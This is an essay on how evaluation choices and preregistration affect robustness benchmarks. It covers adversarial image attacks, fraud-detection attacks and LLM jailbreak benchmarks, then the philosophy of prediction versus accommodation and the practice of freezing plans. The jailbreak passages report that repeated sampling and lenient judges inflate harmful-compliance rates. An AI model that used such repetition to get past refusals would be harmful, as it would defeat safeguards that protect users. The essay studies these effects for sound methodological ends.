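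With multipliers between 0.5 and 10, the Square attack succeeded on 59.9% of 1,000 images in the main comparison but on 69.3% of all 10,000 test images in the later experiment, although the network, ε and query limit were nominally the same. The gap is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images. Something else probably differed between the two runs.

### Perturbation budget

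The order of two models can depend on how much the attacker may change an image. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested 49 published architectures on ImageNet after training them in a similar way. Under PGD, the vision transformer DeiT did better than the convolutional network ResNeXt at ε = 0.5/255 but worse at ε = 2/255. The choice of attack also affected the order. ViT, another transformer, did better than ResNet under AutoAttack but worse under the single-step attack FGSM.

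The reversal between DeiT and ResNeXt may be less interesting than it sounds, because ordinarily trained networks have very little robustness at 2/255. For one ViT, the share of images that survived every attack in the set fell from 22.3% at the smallest budgets to 0.06% at the middle ones. If DeiT and ResNeXt behaved similarly, their order at 2/255 is based on two very low scores.

Two versions of the same ViT provide stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues trained both on attacked images, one with changes of up to 0.5/255 and the other with changes of up to 16/255. The table gives the share of images on which every attack failed. The budgets in brackets apply to attacks that limit the change to each colour value, and the set also includes attacks with other limits.

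| Budget in the test | Trained at 0.5/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (0.5/255) | 75.8% | 51.7% |
| Middle (2/255) | 17.9% | 22.3% |
| Large (8/255) | 0.002% | 7.6% |

Someone promoting the lightly trained version could test only at the small budget and win by 24 points, even though the other version wins at both larger budgets. The rest of the training recipe also differed, so the training budget may not be the only cause of the difference. Tang and colleagues published results at all three budgets, so this is again an example of how someone could select favorable settings, not evidence that anyone did.

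The compute available to an attacker can also change how defences rank. An attacker can partly cancel a defence's random noise by sending the same image several times and averaging the outputs. In a test by Dashtbani and colleagues on 2,000 images, an attacker who did not average succeeded on 56.8% of images against image noise of 0.01 and on 58.9% against feature noise, nearly a tie. When the attacker averaged ten outputs per step, the rates were 82.7% and 71.6%. A team without the compute for ten times as many queries would miss the 11-point advantage of feature noise.

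Even with ε fixed, researchers must decide which altered inputs count. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) study this choice for models that detect financial fraud. An attack that treats a transaction like an image may produce an impossible record, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well it ranked fraudulent records above legitimate ones. When they counted every altered record in a set of online transactions, a neural network came first with 0.109 and a tree-based model came last with 0.037. When they removed the impossible records after the attack, the tree-based model came first with 0.548 and the neural network came last with 0.432.

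That second ranking probably has little to do with robustness. The neural network scored 0.433 with no attack, so hardly any attack was left once the impossible records were removed. Zeng and colleagues also ran a better-aimed attack on a set of loan applications. It kept each record valid during the search and changed only the fields that a borrower controls. The average number of valid, successful alterations rose from 3.7 to 2,832.3 at the same ε. Discarding invalid records afterwards had made the model look safe because nearly all of the earlier attack's search was wasted. Zeng and colleagues reported results under each rule and treat the rule itself as the subject of study.

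### Number of attempts and the scoring rule

Robustness benchmarks for language models often measure how frequently an attack gets a model to comply with a harmful request. The compute budget then includes the number of responses the attacker may collect. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests.

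One model was tested against two of the attacks, here called A and B, under two sets of rules. In the original comparison, A had one response per request, while B could run five searches of up to five rounds each. The second comparison allowed A five responses and limited B to one search of up to five rounds.

| Rules | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 64% |
| Revised | 66% | 16% |

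Attack B's 32-point lead became a 50-point lead for attack A. With 50 requests, each gap has a standard error of about 9 points if the results are independent, so luck in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs, and they acknowledge that they have not measured the variation between runs. They also changed both the number of responses and the number of starting points for attack B at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered more. The two attacks still used different amounts of computation under the revised rules, because attack B also uses the model to plan its next attempt.

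The number of attempts matters even when there is no attack. One of the models complied with none of the 50 unaltered requests when Nguyen and colleagues asked once. When they asked 100 times and counted a request as a success if any response passed, the rate was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on how they judged the responses. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

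1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 attempts.

The 100% came from a rule that counts as a success any response without a phrase from a list of refusals, and the 50% came from a language model that graded the content. The two rules disagreed even more about one of the eight attacks, which ranked first with a 96.0% success rate under the refusal list and last with 2.7% under the grader. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses to this attack and found that 31 did not answer the request at all, so the 96.0% figure is clearly misleading. In other cases it is harder to tell which rule is right, because they had no independent labels to check against.

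Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate quantities worth comparing and both measure those quantities accurately. They show how a published comparison fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older attack on 31%. For their attack, they collected 392 responses per request, eight from each of 49 model settings, and judged the most promising one. For the older attack, they used only one response per request. If every response had just a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

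To find out what the model settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses from each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all of them, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the model's choice of words became more random. This can happen because the single-response rate is an average, which doesn't show how success is spread over the requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest. Both rates are then 20%. If the model instead has a 20% chance of complying each time, whatever the request, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%.

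They also sent 160 unaltered requests from another published benchmark, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of that benchmark's 17 attacks had a reported success rate of 88%, also counting any success in about 50 attempts. The two figures come from different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. Still, a researcher who compares 50 attempts by a new attack with a single plain request credits the attack with many successes that repetition alone can produce.

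A judge can break the second condition even when it is equally accurate for both models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 for one model and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other.

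Neither of these papers shows that anyone picked the number of attempts or the judge after seeing the scores. Huang and colleagues did choose the most promising of 392 responses, but that was part of how they defined their attack. The comparison was lopsided whether they chose their settings before or after seeing the scores.

### Architecture and training

Choices about the model can matter as much as choices about the attack. Tang and colleagues found two convolutional networks, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, with almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy. Under PGD at ε = 0.5/255, they scored 36.6% and 23.7%, respectively. Comparing their size and clean accuracy would not have revealed this gap, and a defence that adds 5 points would look quite different depending on which network was the baseline.

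Training methods also had opposite effects on different networks. Switching the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) from SGD to AdamW raised one small network's score under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%, but it made ResNets less robust in most cases. Tang and colleagues concluded that researchers should train models the same way before comparing their robustness. This removes one source of unfairness, although a single training recipe may still suit some architectures better than others.

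Zimmer and Karame (2026) found in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that the learning rate (the size of each training step) can by itself determine whether a network looks robust. They used two attacks that need no access to the network's internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares altered images on their own models and then tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to guide the attack, here with a limit of 500 queries. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and 1,000 test images.

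| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Zimmer and Karame explain this by how smoothly the network's error changes as the image changes. A higher learning rate tends to produce a smoother network, which resists query attacks better because the attacker has to make larger changes to cause a mistake. But the attacker's own models are usually smooth too, so images altered to fool them fool a smooth target more easily. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet, where increasing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered robust accuracy under the transfer attack from 20% to 11% and raised it under the query attack from 12% to 34%.

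The number of networks in an ensemble can matter just as much. Zimmer and Karame also combined several networks, each trained on a separate part of the data. At the usual learning rate, going from three networks to seven raised robust accuracy from 7% to 63% under the transfer attack but lowered it from 48% to 41% under the query attack.

A team's verdict on a defence may therefore depend on how it trained the undefended network. With the usual learning rate, that network scores 0% under the transfer attack, so almost any defence looks like an improvement. With the lowest learning rate it scores 48%, so a defence that reaches 40% would look harmful. Both baselines are easy to justify, the first as standard practice and the second as a fairly tuned competitor, though the second's clean accuracy is 12 points lower.

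Those experiments report the whole range of learning rates, but Zimmer and Karame also openly selected settings for robustness. They searched 100 combinations of learning rate and other training settings, looking for high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy against both attacks. They then chose the most robust combination that kept clean accuracy within 5 points of the baseline. For a single network, this combination had a robust accuracy of 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack, compared with averages of 8% and 28% over the settings from their earlier experiments.

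Some of this gain may be luck of the kind described in the last section. If the search used the same 1,000 images as the final comparison, and the 100 combinations were equally good with independent errors, the best score would be too high by about 2.5 standard errors on average, or roughly 4 points. An error of that size could explain the entire 2-point gain against the query attack, but it is too small to explain the 43-point gain against the transfer attack. The larger gain is also consistent with the results of varying the learning rate alone.

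## Why should it matter when a setting was chosen, if the scores are the same?

Suppose two teams test the noise defence from the running example, and both report that it raises robust accuracy by 4 points at σ = 0.12. One team fixed that noise scale before running anything. The other ran all 36 configurations, published every result, and then chose σ = 0.12 for its headline result. Both used the same code, seeds and 1,000 images, so their numbers for this configuration are identical.

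The late team has a good reason for choosing σ = 0.12. A product requirement written the year before allows a defence to lower clean accuracy by at most 3 points, and 0.12 was the largest noise scale that met this limit on a separate set of validation images. Both teams had already fixed the large convolutional network and ε = 8/255, so σ was the only setting the late team left open. The standard error of the comparison is again 1.58 points.

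### The case against caring about the date

The 36 results are evidence about the classifiers. Choosing one of them for the headline late doesn't make the network any less robust.

Philosophers call this the problem of prediction versus accommodation. They ask whether a theory gains more support from data it predicted than from data its author built it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a dispute about it in the 1840s. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and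 that ground makes the hypothesis stronger. A mere guess gains nothing by coming first, so if the early team picked 0.12 by drawing lots, Keynes would have no reason to prefer its report.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, makes a similar case from the work of Karl Popper, who measured the severity of a test as

p(e | h, b) / p(e | b)

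where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. Nothing in this ratio depends on when or why the researcher chose h. Popper did not expect scientists to be impartial. He relied on their colleagues to criticise them, and colleagues can do that from the published hypothesis and evidence.

Most people's reactions suggest that timing does matter. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted data that she already had. She seems to be claiming more support for her theory than she has, which makes sense only if accommodating known data gives a theory less support than predicting new data.

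Freezing σ, however, is part of an analysis plan and not quite a prediction. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, separates registering a theoretical prediction, which clarifies how a researcher arrived at a hypothesis, from registering an analysis plan, which clarifies how the researcher produced the evidence. The early team could have frozen σ without expecting its defence to win.

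### The date as a sign of overfitting

A date can be informative without being evidence in its own right, as a thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows (retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the irregular sequence, and predicts heads for toss 100. Another writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Their sequences and the observed results are the same, but the second person's forecast for toss 100 seems far safer to bet on. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, so that person very probably has a reliable method.

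Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The early forecast then has almost no advantage, because anyone can see the pattern behind it. In Maher's version, the timing of the forecast was evidence about a method that nobody could inspect. Weak predictivism is the view that prediction matters only as evidence of something else, while strong predictivism holds that it matters in itself.

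For Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, the something else is overfitting, which means fitting the random error in the data along with the real pattern. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this. In their example, Annie Accommodator builds a theory from a whole data set, while Penny Predictor builds hers from the first part and then accurately predicts the rest. If both arrive at the same theory, its history is irrelevant. It is also irrelevant if readers can compare the two theories with Akaike's estimate of how well a model will predict new data:

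log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so a flexible model is penalized for its closer fit. Readers can't make this comparison if they know neither the theories nor how Penny and Annie built them. For them, Penny's successful predictions are useful evidence that she did not overfit.

Akaike's reasoning applies to a choice among benchmark runs, though his formula doesn't apply directly. A σ chosen because it scored best on these 1,000 images reflects chance features of those images as well as the merits of the defence. The late team's readers can look for this overfitting because they have all 36 results and the rule that picked σ. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, the late date should therefore count little against the team. If the team had published only the 4 points, the date would be one of the few clues readers had to whether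 σ was overfitted.

### Would the test have exposed a useless defence?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo does not accept that identical numbers are always identical evidence. In her account of severe testing, a claim passes a severe test only if the method would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, puts the severity of a properly designed significance test at one minus the p-value. Selection changes that figure. For a useless defence and independent results, it works out as follows:

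| How the team arrived at σ = 0.12 | Chance that a useless defence would have scored below 4 points |
|---|---|
| Chosen without regard to the scores | 99.4% |
| Best of the four noise scales | 97.7% |
| Best of all 36 configurations | 81% |

The score is 4 points in every row, but a useless defence would reach it in about 1 case in 175 under the first procedure and in almost 1 in 5 under the last.

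The results table doesn't show when a setting was chosen, and Mayo has long argued that a claim built from the data can pass a severe test. The philosopher Ronald Giere had objected that such a claim is bound to fit "no matter what". Mayo points out that this could mean no matter what the data are, or no matter whether the claim is true. A class average calculated from students' test scores will fit whatever the scores are, but it would not fit if it were false. Searching a full database for a DNA match can also be a severe test, because a false match is so unlikely. But the best of 36 noisy comparisons tends to look good even when the defence is useless.

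Mayo and the statistician David Cox distinguish between reasons for changing an analysis, which helps with the late team's σ. In their example, which Rubin discusses, a researcher plans to regress y on x but switches to log y on log x after seeing the data. The p-value needs correcting if the researcher tried both and kept the more significant one, but not if the researcher switched because the relation is closer to a straight line on the log scale. The late team's reason is similarly harmless, because clean accuracy on the validation images can't reflect chance variation in the test images. The first row of the table therefore applies.

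As with Gelman and Loken's forking paths, it applies only if the team would have kept to the 3-point limit whatever the scores were. Rubin objects that when the better-justified analysis also gives the stronger result, a follower of Mayo has to find out what the researcher intended. The published results sometimes help. If σ = 0.25 scored higher and the team still chose 0.12, they show that it did not take the best score. But they can't show why the team chose 0.12 if that setting scored highest. Most of the reassurance then comes from the product requirement, which was recorded and dated in advance, although not written as a preregistration.

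*The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (Lakens, 2019) applies the idea of severe testing to preregistration. It argues that a written plan lets other people judge how severe the test was. It adds that the plan doesn't make the study better and may reveal that the study was uninformative.

Lakens illustrates this with a researcher who preregisters a test for a straight-line relationship, finds nothing, and then reports a significant curve. A reviewer who has seen similar curves in unpublished data accepts the switch. The reviewer then gets the raw data and finds that the researcher stopped collecting earlier than planned, and that only one of eight ways of calculating the outcome gives a significant curve. The reviewer now rejects the claim. Lakens considers both judgements reasonable, given what the reviewer knew at the time.

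### When a Bayesian can ignore the selection

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability for each possible true advantage, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994, in a passage that Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, quotes, that selection should make no difference because posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data". Let θ stand for the true advantages in all 36 configurations, D for the 36 results, and s for the team's choice of headline. Then

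P(θ | D, s) ∝ P(θ) · P(D | θ) · P(s | D)

The team can see the results but not the true advantages, so its choice depends on θ only through D. The last factor is therefore the same for every θ and drops out. Anyone who has all 36 results can ignore how the late team chose its headline.

If the team publishes only one result, the reader doesn't have D and may need to allow for how the team selected that result. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) compares two cases. In the first, a laboratory measures ten treatments 20 times each and reports the highest average. If the prior completely describes treatments of this kind, the other nine results carry no information about the winner, and the selection makes no difference. In the second, the laboratory measures a single treatment 200 times, splits the measurements at random into ten equal groups, and reports the highest group average.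 A Bayesian must take this selection into account, because all ten averages estimate the same quantity.

A benchmark usually falls between these cases, because the defence is the same at every noise scale but its true advantage may differ. A hierarchical model uses the results to estimate how much the true advantages vary. Suppose the 36 results average 0.3 points and vary about as much as they would from sampling error alone. The model would then estimate that the true advantages differ little, and would move the estimate for σ = 0.12 most of the way from 4 points to 0.3. It would do the same to the early team's 4 points if the reader knew the other 35 results. Here the Bayesian treats the two teams alike and is less confident in the frozen result than the 99.4% in the table would suggest.

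The product requirement explains why σ = 0.12 matters to the product, but it does little to raise the prior because it is no reason to expect the defence to work better there. An argument from the physics of the images might be such a reason, and it would raise the prior whether the team thought of it before or after the runs, which is close to what Keynes meant.

The weak point of the Bayesian approach is its dependence on the prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities and selected 932 whose measurements stood out. With the correct prior, the Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true value in 95.3% of the selected cases. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, they contained it in 95.1% of all 100,000 cases but only 65.4% of the selected ones. In the discussion of Senn's article, Dawid warns that selection can greatly increase how much the answer depends on the prior.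 For the 4-point result taken alone, a normal prior centred on zero gives an estimate of 3.1 points if its standard deviation is 3 points, and 1.1 points if it is 1 point.

Mayo objects that a Bayesian's assessment can stay the same while the probability of reaching it by mistake rises. Richard Royall, a statistician who measured evidence by likelihoods, accepted that such probabilities matter for planning a study but denied that they matter for interpreting its result. On his view, freezing σ before the run may still be sensible planning, but the results mean the same whether or not it was frozen.

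### What openness can replace

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject both the claim that preregistration solves statistical problems and the milder claim that it prompts researchers to think harder. They argue that what a test can reveal depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that registering a plan does not improve a poor match. Lakens (2025) quotes their view that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary".

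That is true of parts of robustness research. The smoothing formula, for example, limits which noise scales can guarantee a given radius. But no theory predicts which of the invented team's four noise scales should do best against a particular attack, so the team is free to choose by the scores. The criticism is more convincing about the quality of the choice, since a setting fixed in advance can still be a poor one.

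*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) disputes the idea that using data twice invalidates a test. The ordinary t-test takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the same sample, and it is valid because its inventor worked out the right distribution for that procedure. A researcher can even use the data to choose the hypothesis. If the researcher checks which of two groups has the higher average and then runs a one-sided test in that direction, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 10%. Raising the threshold from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors brings it back to 5%.

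The same approach works for the noise defence. If the results are independent, a configuration chosen without regard to the scores needs an advantage of 2.6 points to pass a 5% test, the best of four needs 3.5, and the best of 36 needs 4.7. The late team's 4 points are enough in the first two cases but not in the third. A team that openly took the best of 36 could therefore run a valid test without registering anything. Devezer and colleagues add that preregistration can do harm by committing researchers to a method whose assumptions turn out to be false.

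Their solution requires someone to state the selection rule. A team that tried a few noise scales, disliked some of the results and gradually settled on 0.12 may not be able to say what it would have done with other scores, in which case it has no rule to put into the calculation.

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, thinks readers can usually do without a record of what researchers originally planned, which he calls "historical transparency". He contrasts this with "contemporary transparency", which consists of clear reasons for the current analysis; open data, materials and code; and checks of whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. The late team offers nearly all of this. Its readers can judge the 3-point limit on its merits, see the results at the other noise scales, and rerun the attack.

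Rubin also denies that the number of tests always matters. Suppose a study tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green. He argues that the claim that at least one colour is linked to acne needs a correction for 20 tests, but the claim that green is linked does not, because the other 19 tests have no bearing on it. By this reasoning, the late team can use the ordinary 5% threshold if it makes a claim only about σ = 0.12.

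But readers usually see such a claim because it succeeded. If many teams with useless defences each test 36 configurations and publish a narrow claim about whichever one passes, each test has a 5% error rate, yet every published claim is false. The openness Rubin asks for guards against this, since the other 35 results would make most readers suspicious. It works for the late team but not for a paper that reports a single σ.

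In the later article, Rubin argues that even under Mayo's account, preregistration loses its advantage once researchers may deviate from their plans, because different samples would prompt different deviations and nobody could calculate the true error rate. This conclusion seems too strong. The unknown increase in the error rate may be small, and readers who have both the plan and the data can often calculate the result with and without the deviations.

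### Where the two sides agree

Neither side believes that the date itself changes what the scores mean. Lakens says that preregistration does not automatically make a test more severe, and Lakens (2024) lists other ways to argue for severity, including open lab notebooks, robustness checks and independent replication. Rubin accepts that biased selective reporting is a problem and that a registered plan can expose it. Hitchcock and Sober think the date matters only when readers don't know the theory or the method behind it. All of them treat the date as a substitute for knowing how the researchers selected what they reported. They differ mainly over how often readers can find that out by other means.

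Even 36 published results don't show whether the team tried a fifth noise scale and dropped it, or switched attacks after poor results. Rubin replies that hiding such runs would be fraud, and that a fraudulent researcher could also register a plan after seeing the data. But researchers can leave out steps without thinking of it as hiding anything. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a study in which six doctoral students tried a preregistration form on a prediction task. When asked what they would have done after a disappointing test score, three described steps, such as retuning the model and retesting it, that would probably have made the final score misleading unless reported in full. Hullman also concedes that preregistration is "still an honor system".

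A reader who has the late team's 36 results, its code and last year's product requirement would learn little more from a registration date. But when a paper reports one noise scale and one score, a registration date may be the only evidence that the team didn't choose the noise scale after seeing the score.

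## How is a freeze carried out and made checkable?

The early team in the last section fixed its noise scale before running anything, but readers can't verify this. A proper freeze starts with the claim, covers many more settings than the noise scale, and leaves a record that outsiders can check.

### Claim and pilot

A falsifiable claim specifies the network, the perturbation budget ε and the size of the gain. The invented team claims that the noise defence raises the large convolutional network's robust accuracy by at least 2 percentage points at ε = 8/255. If the team claimed only that "noise makes classifiers more robust", it could answer any bad result by pointing to another network or a smaller ε.

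The team also needs a rule for when to abandon its claim. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, wrote separate rules for success and failure. To succeed, one compression method had to beat a standard alternative by at least three standard deviations across three random seeds. Lu would drop the method if it did no better than the alternative, or if it scored below 0.30, against a predicted 0.55 to 0.75. The method scored 0.054, and Lu dropped it.

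The hypothetical team allows three verdicts. The result supports the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies above 2 points, refutes it if the whole interval lies below 2 points, and is inconclusive otherwise.

At this stage, it helps to check whether the planned test can give a clear result. Suppose the team trains five pairs of defended and undefended networks and tests each pair on its own 1,000 images. The five differences then reflect chance in both the training and the images. With the usual standard error of 1.58 points per pair, the mean of the five has a standard error of 0.71 points. The multiplier for only five differences is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 2 points to either side. The defence would need a measured gain of about 4 points to pass, and the test would refute a useless defence little more than half the time. Variation between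 training runs raises the required gain and lowers the chance of refuting a useless defence. The team can still add pairs now, but not after it has seen scores.

Next, the team separates the pilot data from the evaluation data by setting aside 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for the pilot. It trains on the other 45,000 and leaves the test images untouched. A random split can put near-copies of the same image on both sides. *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a series of four studies on the prompts and other software around language models, split health-survey data by participant so that each person's records stayed in one part.

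In the pilot, the team tries all four noise scales and applies the 3-point limit from the last section, which again gives σ = 0.12. It also strengthens the attack by adding steps and restarts until robust accuracy on the pilot images stops falling. The team can run these trials without a fixed plan, as long as it keeps count of them.

The number of settings tried in a pilot matters because the pilot can shape the claim as well as the final settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a registration template in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried during development. In a simulation with 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, Vaccaro found effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for such choices to change the result, since they have standard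 test sets and metrics. That is less true of robustness benchmarks, where the researcher also chooses the attack.

A team can also register the pilot. For *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), the researchers registered in two parts. The first, registered before the pilot, listed the candidate settings and the criteria for choosing among them. They registered the second after the pilot but before seeing any confirmation data. Their code read the final settings from the pilot results, which left little room to reconsider them.

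The harness researchers were less strict in their fourth study, where they added a hypothesis after seeing the pilot results. Their pilot rules did not allow this. They dated the change and disclosed it in the preregistration. No evaluation data had influenced it, so the later test is still fair, but readers should know that the pilot suggested the hypothesis.

### Writing the plan

The registration can be short. This one leaves the details of training to a configuration file, which the team freezes along with the plan.

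| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the large convolutional network at ε = 8/255, the noise defence raises robust accuracy by at least 2 points |
| Defence | σ = 0.12 in training and at prediction; each prediction is the majority vote over 100 noise draws |
| Undefended network | Same architecture, data and training, without noise |
| Evaluation images | First 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images in file order, 1,000 per pair |
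| Runs | Five pairs; training seeds 1 to 5, attack seeds 101 to 105 |
| Primary comparison | Mean of the five differences in robust accuracy, with a 95% t-interval |
| Verdict | Supported if the whole interval is above 2 points, refuted if it is all below, otherwise inconclusive |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five pairs; nobody sees a score until all five have finished |
| Failed runs | Restart a crashed run once with the same seed; after a second crash, report the pair as missing; no verdict with fewer than four pairs |
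| Software | Python 3.13, PyTorch 2.11.0; code and configuration files attached |
| Pilot history | Four noise scales, three step sizes, 50 to 400 attack steps, all on the 5,000 pilot images |
| Earlier contact | Two team members know the test images from other projects; nobody has run this defence on them |
| Exploratory | Other noise scales, budgets and architectures; results by class |

The attack needs the longest entry, and it is the one that researchers are most tempted to shorten.

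| Vague | Precise |
|---|---|
| Standard attack settings | PGD; no colour value changes by more than 8/255 or leaves the range from 0 to 1; 200 steps of 2/255; ten restarts, each from a random point within the budget; for the defended network, average each gradient over 20 noise draws; keep the restart with the largest final error, then classify that image once, using 100 new noise draws for the defended network |

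The vague entry leaves the number of attack steps open, and that number can greatly change the result. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, a vision transformer kept 60.1% of its correct answers under a PGD attack with 10 steps and 8.4% under one with 200 steps. Another transformer lost only 2 points from the same change. The paper describes 10 steps as the standard convention and cites a large comparison that used 20. A team that had registered "standard attack settings" could try 10 steps and 20, report whichever result looked better, and truthfully say that it had followed its plan.

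The same paper is a good model for a precise entry. It gives two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, with five restarts for each. It also specifies that the first search with the larger step starts from the unaltered image and all the others start from random points.

A freeze also needs to identify models and software precisely. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact version of a model, since a provider can change the model behind a familiar name. They also specify retry limits and rules for excluding malformed responses, which are easy to adjust once the results are in. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims about compressed models, records a fingerprint of its container image, a file that holds the whole software environment. It also discloses the researchers' contact with the data before registration.

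Even a detailed plan can be ambiguous. In the first harness study, the plan gave a general rule for when a claim fails, followed by two specific cases that didn't cover every possibility. After seeing the results, the researchers decided that the general rule took precedence, so one claim counted as failed instead of inconclusive. They could point out that the analysis code, which they had also frozen, already applied the general rule. A plan should state which to follow if the text and the code disagree.

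### Running it once and logging changes

The team now runs the evaluation once. It can restart a crashed run under the rule in the plan, but it can't use a disappointing score as a reason to repeat a completed run.

Software can help enforce a freeze. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a language-model experiment, used a program that rechecked the frozen files before each main stage and stopped if the code had changed. Lu planned a similar script that would block publication if no earlier plan existed, but later found no evidence that anyone had switched it on. Lu concluded that the date on the plan is "a record, not a gate". Before relying on such a check, a team should change one character in a copy of the plan and see whether the program stops.

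Following a plan sometimes means giving up a result the researchers wanted. The third harness study required at least 1,000 test questions for a confirmatory comparison. One set of forecasting questions had 977, so the researchers ran it as an exploratory comparison with no verdict.

When a team departs from its plan, it should record the date, the change, the reason and what it had already seen. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that language models invent, includes a log of 20 later changes. The researchers made 13 of them before their first live check of the package registries, and six after it but before seeing any result for the groups they were comparing. The last entry records a safety check made after the analysis. Readers can use this order to decide which changes to examine most closely, since only a change made after seeing a result can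 depend on that result.

The team can also agree in advance which changes are harmless. The harness researchers allowed a change only if it left the requests, the scoring and the order of calls unchanged and came with a written note and a dry run. Any other change required a new registration. Under a similar rule, the invented team could move its runs to another machine after checking that the outputs match, but it could not alter the attack's step size.

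If a team finds a mistake after seeing the results, it should report the analysis with and without the correction. Lu reported a correlation of 0.523 that passed its registered check, then discovered that the data included filler text. Without the filler, the correlation was 0.047. Lu published both numbers, so readers can see what the plan produced and why it was wrong.

A rule about deviations can also be too harsh. In the preregistration for the fourth harness study, the researchers promised to save a list of fingerprints of every request before the first call on the replication data. The software instead saved several lists, each just before the calls it covered. The researchers disclosed this early on but did not class it as a deviation. After the results were in, a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, found that this was a deviation under their own rules, and that any deviation made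 every result merely descriptive. The researchers accepted this, so the five of 12 claims that had met their criteria were no longer labeled as having met them, although none of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis report changed. This was scrupulous, but the penalty seems out of proportion to the fault. A better rule would specify which kinds of deviation affect which claims.

Any analysis outside the plan is exploratory. The invented team can still run the other 35 configurations and look at animals and vehicles separately, and it may learn more from this work than from the main comparison. But it can't present a result from that search as though it had planned the test.

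### What the record can prove

A team can record its plan in several ways, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the date.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the plan | The text is the same as when someone calculated the hash | When that was |
| Commit in a private repository | The order of changes, according to the team | Whether the dates are real |
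| Commit pushed to a public host | The host had this version by a certain time | Whether the team had seen scores |
| Entry in a public registry | The registry had the plan by a certain time | Whether the team had seen scores |
| Hash with an independent timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | Whether the team had seen scores or made other plans |

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the team publishes the hash early and the plan later, any reader can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan has not changed. In the calibration study with the two-part registration, the protocol lists the hash of each frozen file, so the protocol's own hash covers them all.

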